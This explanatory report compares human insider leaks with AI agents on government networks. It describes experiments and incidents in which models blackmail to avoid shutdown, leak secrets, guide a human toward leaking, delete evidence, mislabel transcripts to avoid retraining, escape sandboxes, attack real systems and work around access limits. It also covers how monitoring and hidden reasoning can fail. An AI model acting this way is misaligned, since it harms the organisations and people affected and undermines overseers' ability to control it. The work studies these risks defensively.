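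The other illustration is about how many places an insider can reach at once. It uses a hypothetical 10,000 sessions of an AI component, each with a 0.1% chance of misconduct, such as sending a secret to the wrong person. The 0.1% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured the real rate on a military network.

First suppose that the faults are independent, so that misconduct in one session makes it no more likely in the next. The expected number of cases is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The actual number will be between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, and the chance of no cases is about one in 22,000. Because cases occur fairly steadily, an agency can count them and see whether a new safeguard reduces them.

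Now suppose that all 10,000 sessions run the same model, and there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a fault that makes every session misbehave. Otherwise, none does. The expected number of misbehaving sessions is still 10 (0.001 × 10,000), but an agency will usually see none and very occasionally see 10,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, rises from about 3 to about 316.

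In a workforce of 10,000 people, staff have different upbringings, debts and friends, so their reasons for leaking are mostly independent. Some causes do affect many of them together, such as an unpopular war or a recruiter who works through a whole office, and one leaker may inspire another. But nothing makes all 10,000 turn on their employer at once. Insider programmes can therefore reasonably assume that most staff are loyal at any given moment, and rely on them to notice the few who are not. An AI component can't be monitored this way if all its sessions share a fault, because no unaffected session is left to report the others.

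A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when sessions can share a fault. If 10,000 independent sessions run for a month without an incident, the agency has good evidence that the incident rate is far below 0.1%. But if the sessions share a fault that only a certain date or phrase triggers, a month without incidents shows only that nothing has triggered it yet. Each model update may also introduce a new fault of this kind. If the chance is 0.1% per update, the chance over twenty updates is about 2%.

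When a shared fault makes every session misbehave, an inspector can find the problem by examining any one of them, and the developer can correct them all at once. If only ten of 10,000 sessions misbehave, each for its own reasons, an inspector who checks 500 at random has only about a 39% chance of seeing at least one. But by the time anyone inspects a session with the shared fault, all 10,000 may already have sent something.

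Real components fall between the two cases. Copies of one model receive different instructions and documents, and their answers vary by chance, so a fault may appear in only some sessions. A planted instruction in a shared document might affect only the 500 sessions that open it. GenAI.mil also offers models from several companies, because the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT alongside Gemini in August 2026. If three unrelated models each handled a third of the sessions, and each had a 0.1% chance of a fault shared by all its sessions, the chance of at least one disaster would triple to about 0.3%. But each disaster would usually involve 3,333 sessions instead of 10,000. Models trained on similar data may be vulnerable to the same attack, though, and then dividing the sessions would protect less than this calculation suggests.

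The damage from a shared fault also depends on which accounts the sessions use. With a service account that can read everything, a single bad session can disclose the whole archive, and the other 9,999 may only disclose the same files again. With delegated credentials, each session can reach only what one user may see. This protects well against independent faults, because ten bad sessions expose at most what ten users can open. It protects much less against a shared fault, because 10,000 sessions acting for 10,000 different users can together reach everything that any of those users can open.

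## Experiments that put models in an insider's position

An account with broad permissions does harm only if its user discloses something. To test whether models would disclose information, researchers give a model a job at a fictional company, with an email account and company files, and write events into the files that might tempt it to leak. The staff are also fictional, so a leak exposes no real secrets.

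### The 2025 espionage test

Most of this work builds on *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its researchers tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, the model worked for a fictional firm, had access to confidential defence documents that a rival firm wanted, and could send email without anyone's approval.

The researchers varied two pressures on the model, according to NDTV's report on the study. One was a goal conflict, in which the model's instructions gave it a goal and company emails revealed that the firm was abandoning that goal while the rival still pursued it. The other was a threat of replacement by a newer model. Under these pressures, models from across the industry sometimes gave the secrets away. When the researchers removed both pressures, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception, which suggests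 that access to the documents was not enough to produce leaks.

The best-known figures come from a companion scenario, in which the model discovers that a person about to shut it down is having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the person in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These figures measure how often models threaten to disclose something, so they can't be used as estimates of how often models hand documents to a rival.

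### Newer models in the same tests

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, reran the espionage and blackmail scenarios on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. None of the 48 runs produced a harmful action, and the models refused outright in all 24 espionage runs. The blackmail results are less clear because, under one of the two prompts, the response limit cut off every run before the model had finished declining.

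With only six espionage runs per model, a model that leaks 39% of the time would still show no leaks about one time in twenty. Cooper and Velásquez also suspect that developers' training now covers these scenarios, which have been public for a year. They think a real test would need harder and less familiar ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it changed its own models, traces the 2025 behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples for Claude 4 were conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model was given tools and a crisis, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a simulated research project more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

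Their attempts to fix the problem show that a model may learn little from examples of good conduct alone. They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in the tests. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A different set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of test-like transcripts with one twenty-eighth as much text.

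The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward have achieved perfect scores on these tests. But Anthropic trained two of its released models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, directly on imitations of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which scored 0% without that training. An agency that saw only the test scores could not have told Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 apart.

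### Models that report wrongdoing unasked

Some human leakers have said they acted out of conscience. Manning told her court-martial that she hoped the files would start a public debate about the wars, and Snowden said the public should decide whether the surveillance he revealed was justified. Models sometimes do something that looks similar when they come across evidence of wrongdoing during an ordinary task and report it unasked.

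Agrawal and colleagues tested models in staged cases of misconduct in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) and found that whistleblowing rates varied widely between model families. Telling the model to act morally raised the rates substantially, while giving it a more complex task, or more tools and a clear workflow, lowered them.

Their broad definition of whistleblowing covers unrequested messages to a company's own compliance team as well as to regulators or the press, as Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whistleblowing and the machine*. Slavkovik and colleagues use a definition from research on people that requires disclosure to an outside body able to correct the wrong. This difference is decisive for an agency with secrets, because the agency would usually want a message to go to its own inspector general, while a message to a newspaper is a leak. A high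 whistleblowing rate under the broad definition may therefore include very few leaks.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, counted only messages that sent confidential information outside the organisation. In their scenario, the model acts as Atlas, a team assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. The company is about to announce that its new model withstands a certain attack at 150 examples. Atlas finds an older test in which the new model failed at 15. Managers look into its concern and tell it to drop the matter.

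Thirteen models, run 20 times each, sent confidential information outside in nine of 260 runs (3.5%). Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three runs, six other models did so in one run each, and the remaining six never did. The rates for individual models are very uncertain. The true rate for Opus 4.7 could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%, and the rate for a model with no leaks could be as high as 16%.

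This count leaves out the study's main example, because a person sent the message. In that run, Atlas was Claude Opus 4.5. It raised its concern with the head of evaluations, then the team leader, then the company's leadership, and at first it accepted their decision. After the launch, the head of evaluations resigned and the old test folder disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who had been asking it what was going on. It gave her the evidence, explained how a person could get it to outsiders, and kept her informed as other companies praised the misleading result. It also warned her that she might lose her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. When she decided to act, it helped her word a harmless-looking question for a channel that other companies could read, and she posted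 it.

Another AI model played Jenny and her colleagues under instructions never to suggest going outside the company, so the idea came from Atlas. A ban on outgoing email does not close this route, which needs a cleared person who trusts the assistant. Personnel security practitioners like Martin and Mercer would recognise it as recruitment, except that here the software was the insider with the evidence.

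Like someone who leaks for reasons of conscience, Atlas believed, correctly within the story, that the public was being misled, and it tried official channels first. But Jenny would have faced the consequences. Manning and Snowden knew they might go to prison, and that prospect presumably deters many people who share their views. Atlas had no comparable deterrent, although its written reasoning showed concern for what might happen to Jenny.

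The same models can hide wrongdoing just as readily. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages show that an employee has found evidence of fraud, has gone to meet the chief executive and is now bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asks the model to delete everything the employee wrote that day. The model deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs, and in 85 of those it first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or the violence. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large complied every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time but did nothing to help the employee, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help in all ten of its runs.

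The same model can even help a wrongdoer in one run of a scenario and report him in another. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a company founder who had secretly paid himself $35,000 while closing the business down. In 13 of 20 runs, the model altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. In another run, it passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and, after he had told it to stop, warned the investors while he was away. A human colleague who helped with a cover-up and then exposed it would seem very strange, but in a model the two behaviors may only reflect variation between runs.

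People disagree about what a model in this position should do. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse to help with wrongdoing but should not act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Under Anthropic's, Claude should prefer the most cautious course, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. Slavkovik and colleagues think machines should be able to report the organisations that make or deploy them, within rules. Rivasseau notes that an earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models would secretly report crimes to the American or Chinese authorities, but did not specify which answer was right. A military user would almost certainly have to specify one.

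### Giving a model somewhere to take its concerns

Employers often give staff a confidential channel for complaints, hoping that someone with a grievance will use it before doing something worse. Francesca Gomez tested whether this works on models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The study is the most direct test so far of whether a measure designed for people also works on AI.

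Gomez ran Anthropic's blackmail scenario about 66,600 times across ten models to test preventive measures drawn from two approaches to human misconduct. One approach describes how personal weaknesses and stress can lead an employee step by step to a harmful act. The other, from criminology, changes a person's surroundings to make an offence harder or less tempting. The main measure was a channel for escalating the model's concern to somebody outside the dispute, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review. The models resorted to blackmail in about 39% of runs without any measures, about 1.2% with the channel, and about 0.9% with both the channel and emailed bulletins about compliance.

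That is a very large effect, and easy to obtain, but it doesn't show that the measure works on models for the same reason as on people. A complaints channel may calm an angry employee because somebody listens, whereas the model may only have needed a permitted action that served its goal, since a guaranteed pause delays the event the blackmail was meant to prevent. If so, a channel that offered a sympathetic hearing but no pause might do much less. The experiment also measured blackmail, and leaks might not fall by as much. The channel also didn't deal with everything that went wrong without it. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, had used sensitive information as leverage even when the scenario contained neither a goal conflict nor an imminent threat, so an employer could not have relied on a visible dispute as a warning.

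Lynch and colleagues later provided some evidence on the same idea, using a task that involves misreporting instead of blackmail. They asked models to read transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction, and to label whether the AI had complied. The correct label was always that it had not, but the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse such instructions. The refused instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, or the surveillance of citizens, so a model might well have approved of the refusals. With only two labels available, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong one in 85.6% of calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 82.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%.

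The researchers then added a third label that let the model decline to answer. Wrong labels fell to 4.4% for Mythos Preview, 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 16.7% for Opus 4.8. An approved way to object helped again, though less reliably than in Gomez's experiment. But the Claude models mostly declined, and none returned the correct label. An agency that gives an AI component such an option has to be ready for the component to decline work, perhaps including work the agency considers essential. The work these models object to includes surveillance, which Snowden also objected to.

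Atlas shows what can happen when a reporting channel exists but using it brings no result. Its earlier reports had led to corrections and praise, and it exhausted the official route before looking for another. But it lacked a reviewer independent of the people it was complaining about, which Gomez's channel had provided.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose a fuller arrangement. A report would go first to internal compliance, then to an independent auditor and a regulator if the first step failed or the case was urgent. The institution would check that the reporting agent had legitimate access to the information and that the evidence did not contradict the agent's claim, and it would hide the agent's identity from most investigators. Sending secret information through a reporting channel that the rules did not authorise would count as an unauthorised disclosure. This would give models roughly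 what good whistleblowing laws give people, but it is still only a proposal. On a classified network, every auditor and regulator involved would also need a clearance.

### Disclosure with no dispute at all

The scenarios above all contain a conflict. In ordinary office tasks there is none, and models disclose things anyway.

*CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models as office assistants that had to use some of the information available to them and hold back the rest. The models broke confidentiality in 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.9% (Grok 3) of cases. They generally leaked less to outsiders than within the company, and more to superiors than to subordinates. This is somewhat reassuring about leaks to the press and foreign governments, but less so about breaches of need-to-know rules inside an agency.

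In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), agents were good at protecting obvious secrets, such as passwords, but did worse when the decision took judgement. Some left customers' details in a summary meant for the public. One gave a customer internal risk information that only a supervisor should have seen, then reported that it had not done so. A user could also get information the agent had no authority to release by continuing to push for it.

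*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network used by thousands of agents. An agent was eight times more likely to disclose sensitive information after it had seen another agent do so. Across OpenAI's models, the rate of privacy violations was 45.3%, compared with 20% in an earlier test that used single questions. Explicit instructions to protect privacy lowered the rate, but it stayed above 37.8%. The calculation that assumes 10,000 sessions fail independently would be too optimistic for agents that can read each other's posts.

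These rates are many times higher than the 3.5% in the whistleblowing scenario. The comparison is rough because the studies count different things, and a customer's phone number in a summary is less sensitive than a defence secret. Most of these disclosures are probably closer to accidental spills than to deliberate leaks. An agency that prepared only for models that leak to serve a cause would therefore miss what seems to be the more common problem.

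### What a motive is in a model

People who leak usually have a history that an investigator can reconstruct, such as a debt or a quarrel at work. In the experiments, the model's comparable history is often a few paragraphs it read minutes earlier.

Changing those paragraphs changes the behaviour. In the 2025 study, the leaks almost stopped when the researchers removed the goal conflict and the threat. In the labelling experiment, researchers changed one sentence so that the label for compliance became the one that would train refusals away. In the runs where Opus 4.8 could not decline, its error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. No one had paid or recruited the model, and it had no time to become resentful.

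A harmless-sounding goal can supply the motive. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model instructed to serve American interests. It reasoned that it could not serve them if it was shut down, so it should use an executive's affair to prevent the shutdown. An intelligence agency might easily write such an instruction, and would probably see it as a statement of loyalty.

Even Atlas, whose concern seemed to grow over weeks, did not retain it as a person would. Between simulated days the researchers reset the model's memory to a short summary, from which it worked out what had happened and what it had been trying to do. Deleting three sentences from the summary might have ended the episode, but a human analyst's disillusionment can't be erased that way.

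The text is only part of the cause. Rivasseau's prompt was the same for every model, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused and GPT-4.1 always obeyed, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them. The experiments suggest that training determines how a model tends to respond to a given kind of situation, while the instructions and documents determine how it interprets the situation it is in. That is less fixed than the slightly wrong goal that *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes. It is also hard to tell why a model acted as it did. Lynch and colleagues treat its written reasoning with caution because that reasoning may not reflect what produced the action.

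This makes a security officer's usual search for warning signs much less useful. After an incident, though, the officer can read every instruction the component received and rerun the situation with different wording to find out what caused the incident.

### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Critics object that these situations would hardly ever arise. NDTV noted that the models in the 2025 study had only two options, whereas a real employee could call a lawyer or wait until Monday. In Rivasseau's scenario, the chief executive more or less confesses to a violent crime in a message to the software. Lynch and colleagues say they searched for failures and adjusted the details of their scenarios, mostly against a few models, until they found them. A model may also notice that such a story is a test.

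Much of this is right, so the 96% for blackmail and the 3.5% for outside disclosure are not forecasts of what a component will do on a real network. Comparisons between companies' models are also weak, since a model may look safe only because the researchers spent less time looking for its particular weakness.

The researchers reply that they set out to learn what models can do, much as an engineer loads a bridge well beyond normal traffic. That is reasonable, but an artificial scenario can also make a model look better than it is. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

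A stronger reply applies to military and intelligence networks. The leaks in these tests were set off by documents, which an adversary could write. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a model to believe its agency had betrayed its mission would need to get a convincing file into a collection the model reads, but the unlikely events in the file would not have to happen. A more contrived story would take more work, but intelligence services have long invented elaborate stories to deceive people, and they could test a story on the model in advance.

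The objection is weak against the office tests, where agents disclosed information while summarising support tickets or answering a persistent customer. Agents already do these ordinary tasks for real organisations.

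## What incidents with deployed AI agents show

Incidents on real systems are a useful check on these experiments because no researcher wrote a scenario to tempt the model. Several came to light in 2026. Few involved secrets, and some began as tests that went beyond their intended limits, but they provide evidence on whether anyone notices when an AI agent does something it should not.

### A personal agent on a Pentagon system

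The incident most like a leak from a military network has the weakest public evidence. A contractor for the consulting firm Accenture reportedly connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system, which several intelligence agencies use, runs on NIPRNet and holds controlled unclassified information, sensitive material that somebody has to review before release. WIRED published the allegations on 29 October 2026, citing sources, and *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them.

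According to WIRED's sources, the contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it administrator access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent worked on the network for two months and saved its code into the system. Its tasks required internet access, and while online it appears to have sent the login credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site, but reported that NIST had flagged it as high risk. A flaw there could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials.

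An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that an independent investigation had found the allegations "to be without merit" and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not say who had investigated or which part of the story was wrong, and the Defense Department does not comment on the status of its networks. Contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and WIRED's sources said that Accenture at first did not report this one.

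If the account is accurate, the Pentagon had authorised the contractor but not the agent, so the agent was not an insider in the usual sense. Nobody had submitted the software for approval, so nobody could have screened it. The closest human parallel is Snowden's use of credentials that colleagues gave him, except that here the borrower was a program and did not need to deceive anyone. The system's logs would presumably have recorded the agent's actions as the contractor's.

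Nothing in the description of the incident suggests a motive either. The agent seems to have sent the passwords out while doing its work, which would make this a spill. It could not have happened the same way on SIPRNet, because a personal Claude account needs an internet connection to reach the model.

### Forms, tokens and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers incidents in which the company was both the developer and the user. Anthropic sorted them into four kinds:

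- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

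The best-documented case needed no special access. On 18 July 2026, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records.

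A spam filter had therefore prevented any harm without anyone knowing that an AI wrote the tip. The police had the evidence all along but had no reason to look for it, much as the Army had logs of Manning's downloads.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This might look like diligence in an employee, but it would be dangerous on a classified network, where the system often enforces need to know by refusing requests. An analyst who cannot open a file usually accepts the refusal, while an agent that treats it as a technical problem may look for another way in, even with no grievance and no interest in the secret itself.

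The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement. It still took the fairly drastic step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### Hacking tests that reached real companies

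The most serious confirmed incidents came from tests of how well models can hack. In a typical test, called "capture the flag", the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers remove the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, because they would hide what it can do.

OpenAI disclosed the first of these incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. OpenAI had put the models in a sealed sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability. They had no permission to reach anything outside the sandbox and obtained the access themselves.

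In response to the disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had broken into systems belonging to three organisations. The models had not needed to escape, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that ran the evaluations, had left the environment connected to the internet. Claude's prompt falsely described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

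Claude Mythos 5 used the connection to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library where programmers download Python code. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, reports that 15 systems downloaded and ran the malware before it was removed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs and that an internal research model attacked other outside systems.

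Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a fourth one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They learned from them that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January.

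The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the main case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI described this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and concluded that no harm had resulted.

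The fake accounts are the part of these incidents that most resembles a human spy's tactics, because using false names to persuade a stranger to accept bad code takes planning and deceit. But the model was trying to solve a test exercise, and a security officer would have found no cause that it served.

### Who noticed, and when

Teixeira's colleagues shared night shifts with him and saw him write on a post-it note, but nobody works alongside an AI agent in this way. These incidents partly confirm the worry that an AI component can misbehave unobserved. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before then it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews only afterwards, on a sample of transcripts.

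The delays in discovering the AI incidents were long, and they do not look dramatically shorter than those in the human cases. About seven months passed between the January incident and its discovery. The CIA took almost eleven months to learn of the Vault 7 theft, and Teixeira posted secrets for about fourteen months. AISI was quicker. It ran its test in July and published its first report on 4 August, so it took five weeks at most, but it had only 43 runs to examine, few enough for people to read.

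The four human leaks became known after somebody published the material, whereas Anthropic found its break-ins in its own records, without a victim complaining or stolen files appearing online. An agent's transcript can include the instructions it received, its written reasoning, each command it issued and the reply, and no investigator has had a comparable record for a human leaker.

Records on this scale are useful only if they can be searched. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person reading one a minute for eight hours a day more than fifty years.

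The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test, since a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic also used Claude to judge Claude, so the reviewer may have shared more blind spots with the models it reviewed than a human would share with a colleague.

Automated monitoring can also stop an action before it happens, which a colleague rarely can. The colleague who asked Snowden about his full drive, for example, had no way to stop him. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious, to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person.

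This classifier is designed to detect a particular kind of misconduct, and probably would not flag an agent that put a secret into an email it had permission to send. The person who receives an alert also has to take it seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer. Teixeira's superiors played down warnings about someone they knew, but people can evidently play down warnings about software too, even though they feel no loyalty to it.

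The records help only whoever holds them. In the Accenture case, the Pentagon might have had its own server logs, but the contractor or Anthropic would presumably have held the transcripts from a personal account. The Pentagon would then have known the least about why the agent acted as it did, even though it had the most to lose. Similarly, the Philadelphia police could see the tip but not the task that had produced it.

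### Running the incident again

Investigators can come close to rerunning an incident involving a model by giving the model the same situation again with one detail changed. They can't do this with a human leaker like Teixeira, for example by repeating his first night shift with a monitored printer to see what he does.

AISI replayed its July incident. To test whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it took the whole internet to be part of the exercise, AISI told it in some replays that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate at which it attacked. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

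A mistake about what was real therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the model disregarded what AISI told it. It may have, since a model can judge only from the text it is given, and testers often put false statements in that text. Either way, Mythos 5 could give a reassuring answer when asked about the ethics of the attack and then carry out the attack when it had a task to finish. This matters for anyone who hopes to screen models by interviewing them.

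The replays were less conclusive about whether the problem is going away. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be due to the models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

In August, Anthropic gave a preliminary explanation of its own July incidents. It suspected "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models saw evidence that they were on the real internet but interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It also found them reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm for a narrow goal. It partly blamed the tests. In one, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to doubt that anything they reached was real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should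 not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first remains a clear order even if somebody has misconfigured the network.

Anthropic also tested whether the recklessness could come from faulty training tasks. Much of a model's training consists of tasks that a program scores automatically, and some have faults that let a model score well by cheating. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments with such faults, then put it into simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

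This result gives investigators a new place to look for causes, in the model's training. Investigators of a human leak ask about debts and quarrels but can't test the answer by raising the same person differently, whereas a developer can train a second model differently. The result does not prove that faulty tasks caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspects only that they played a part, and the simulations may have differed from real systems in important ways because a second AI model supplied all the responses.

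Investigators can also replay an incident only if somebody has kept the same version of the model, its full instructions and the replies its tools gave it. If an agency rents the model, the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone notices a problem. A live website may have changed as well, so the investigators would have to imitate the original. Even then, a model that attacked in one run may behave well in the next, so investigators need many replays to learn much.

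### Reasoning that leaves things out

The model's written reasoning is the part of a transcript closest to what a watchful colleague might notice. A model often writes out its plan before acting, so a monitor can flag a bad one. Anthropic advises outside testers to monitor this reasoning continuously, along with the model's actions and network traffic.

The method works only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is going to do, and training can accidentally teach it to stop. If a developer lowers a model's score whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model can raise its score either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The training rewards both equally.

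Someone who read only the reasoning would see an improvement but could not tell whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts or had only stopped mentioning them.

Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach models to hide what they are really thinking. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and froze changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild the system. So even a developer that knows the danger can make this error. An agency that buys a model can't tell from the transcripts whether this has happened, and has to rely on the developer to discover the error and report it.

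To catch a shortcut that the model leaves out of its reasoning, somebody has to check what the model did. An agent's actions are harder to conceal than its reasons, since opening a file or sending a message leaves a record outside the model, provided that the agent can't alter the log. But actions can be ambiguous without reasons. For example, an agent that opens 400 personnel files may be checking for duplicates. Even unreliable reasoning is more than investigators had on Teixeira, but it becomes dangerous when an organisation treats the lack of anything suspicious in it as proof that nothing happened and stops checking what the agent did.

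### From discovered incidents to a rate

These cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary AI component in an office would misbehave. Anthropic's broad search found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but the transcripts varied widely, and in many of them the model had no internet connection to misuse. AISI's test had nine in 43, or about one in five, but the model had a hacking task, a live connection and no cyber safeguards. Anthropic also points out that such tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, so they are unusually likely to produce this behaviour.

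The discovered cases are also a selective sample. Claude appears in most of them, which may reflect Anthropic's searching and publishing more than its models' behaviour. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune, but a company that never searched would have nothing to disclose. Searches can also miss some kinds of incident. Anthropic's first scan looked for traces of the internet, so it could find break-ins at outside companies but would miss a component that showed one analyst a file meant for another.

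No known incident with an AI agent has been as serious as the leaks by Manning, Snowden or Teixeira. The confirmed cases involved malware on 15 systems, attacks on a few organisations and a form that went to a spam folder. Nobody has reported an agent passing an archive of classified documents to an outsider. This is only mildly reassuring because agents have spent far less time on classified networks than people have, and many of the Pentagon's agents work on unclassified material.

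The Accenture case also shows how an agent's part in a larger loss could go unrecorded. If the passwords did leave NIPRNet, the harm depends on who obtained them. A thief who used them to copy documents months later would appear in the logs as an administrator with a valid login, and investigators might never connect the theft to the agent.

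## Security measures adopted after leaks, tested against an AI component

After each large leak, US agencies adopted measures to prevent another. They designed these measures for people, so most rely on something that is true of people, such as that they fear prison or have to carry secrets out of a building. Before reusing a measure for an AI component, an agency needs to know whether the same is true of the component. It also needs to know whether the measure worked on people, and there is little evidence that these measures did.

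### Limits on access

In November 2010, when WikiLeaks announced that it would publish the State Department cables Manning had leaked, the department suspended access to its cable database from SIPRNet. After that, no SIPRNet user could copy a cable from the database, whatever their motives, and an AI component on the network couldn't have done so either. The suspension also cut off soldiers who used embassy reports in their work.

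The Defense Department wanted finer limits on what each user could see. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, Takai and Ferguson (2011) told a Senate committee that the department would issue smart cards to 500,000 SIPRNet users by the end of 2012 and require the cards for access to the network's web servers by mid-2013. A server could eventually use each person's identity and role to decide what to show them, but someone would first have to sort users into roles and decide what each role needed. The two officials said the cards might keep a financial analyst out of most intelligence files, but a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". Manning was an intelligence analyst, so the plan might not have narrowed her access by much.

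Snowden's case raised a different problem, the number of people with administrator privileges. In June 2013 the NSA began drawing up 40 measures called "Secure the Net", one of which was to reduce that number. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) audited seven of the 40. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two in part. It had not effectively carried out the other three, including the reduction in privileged users.

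Before the reform, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. It had tracked them in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. In the summer of 2013 it withdrew privileges from some users and made them reapply, and it recorded the reduction as complete. The number of privileged users then rose steadily. The figures are redacted in the declassified report, which became public in 2017 according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017).

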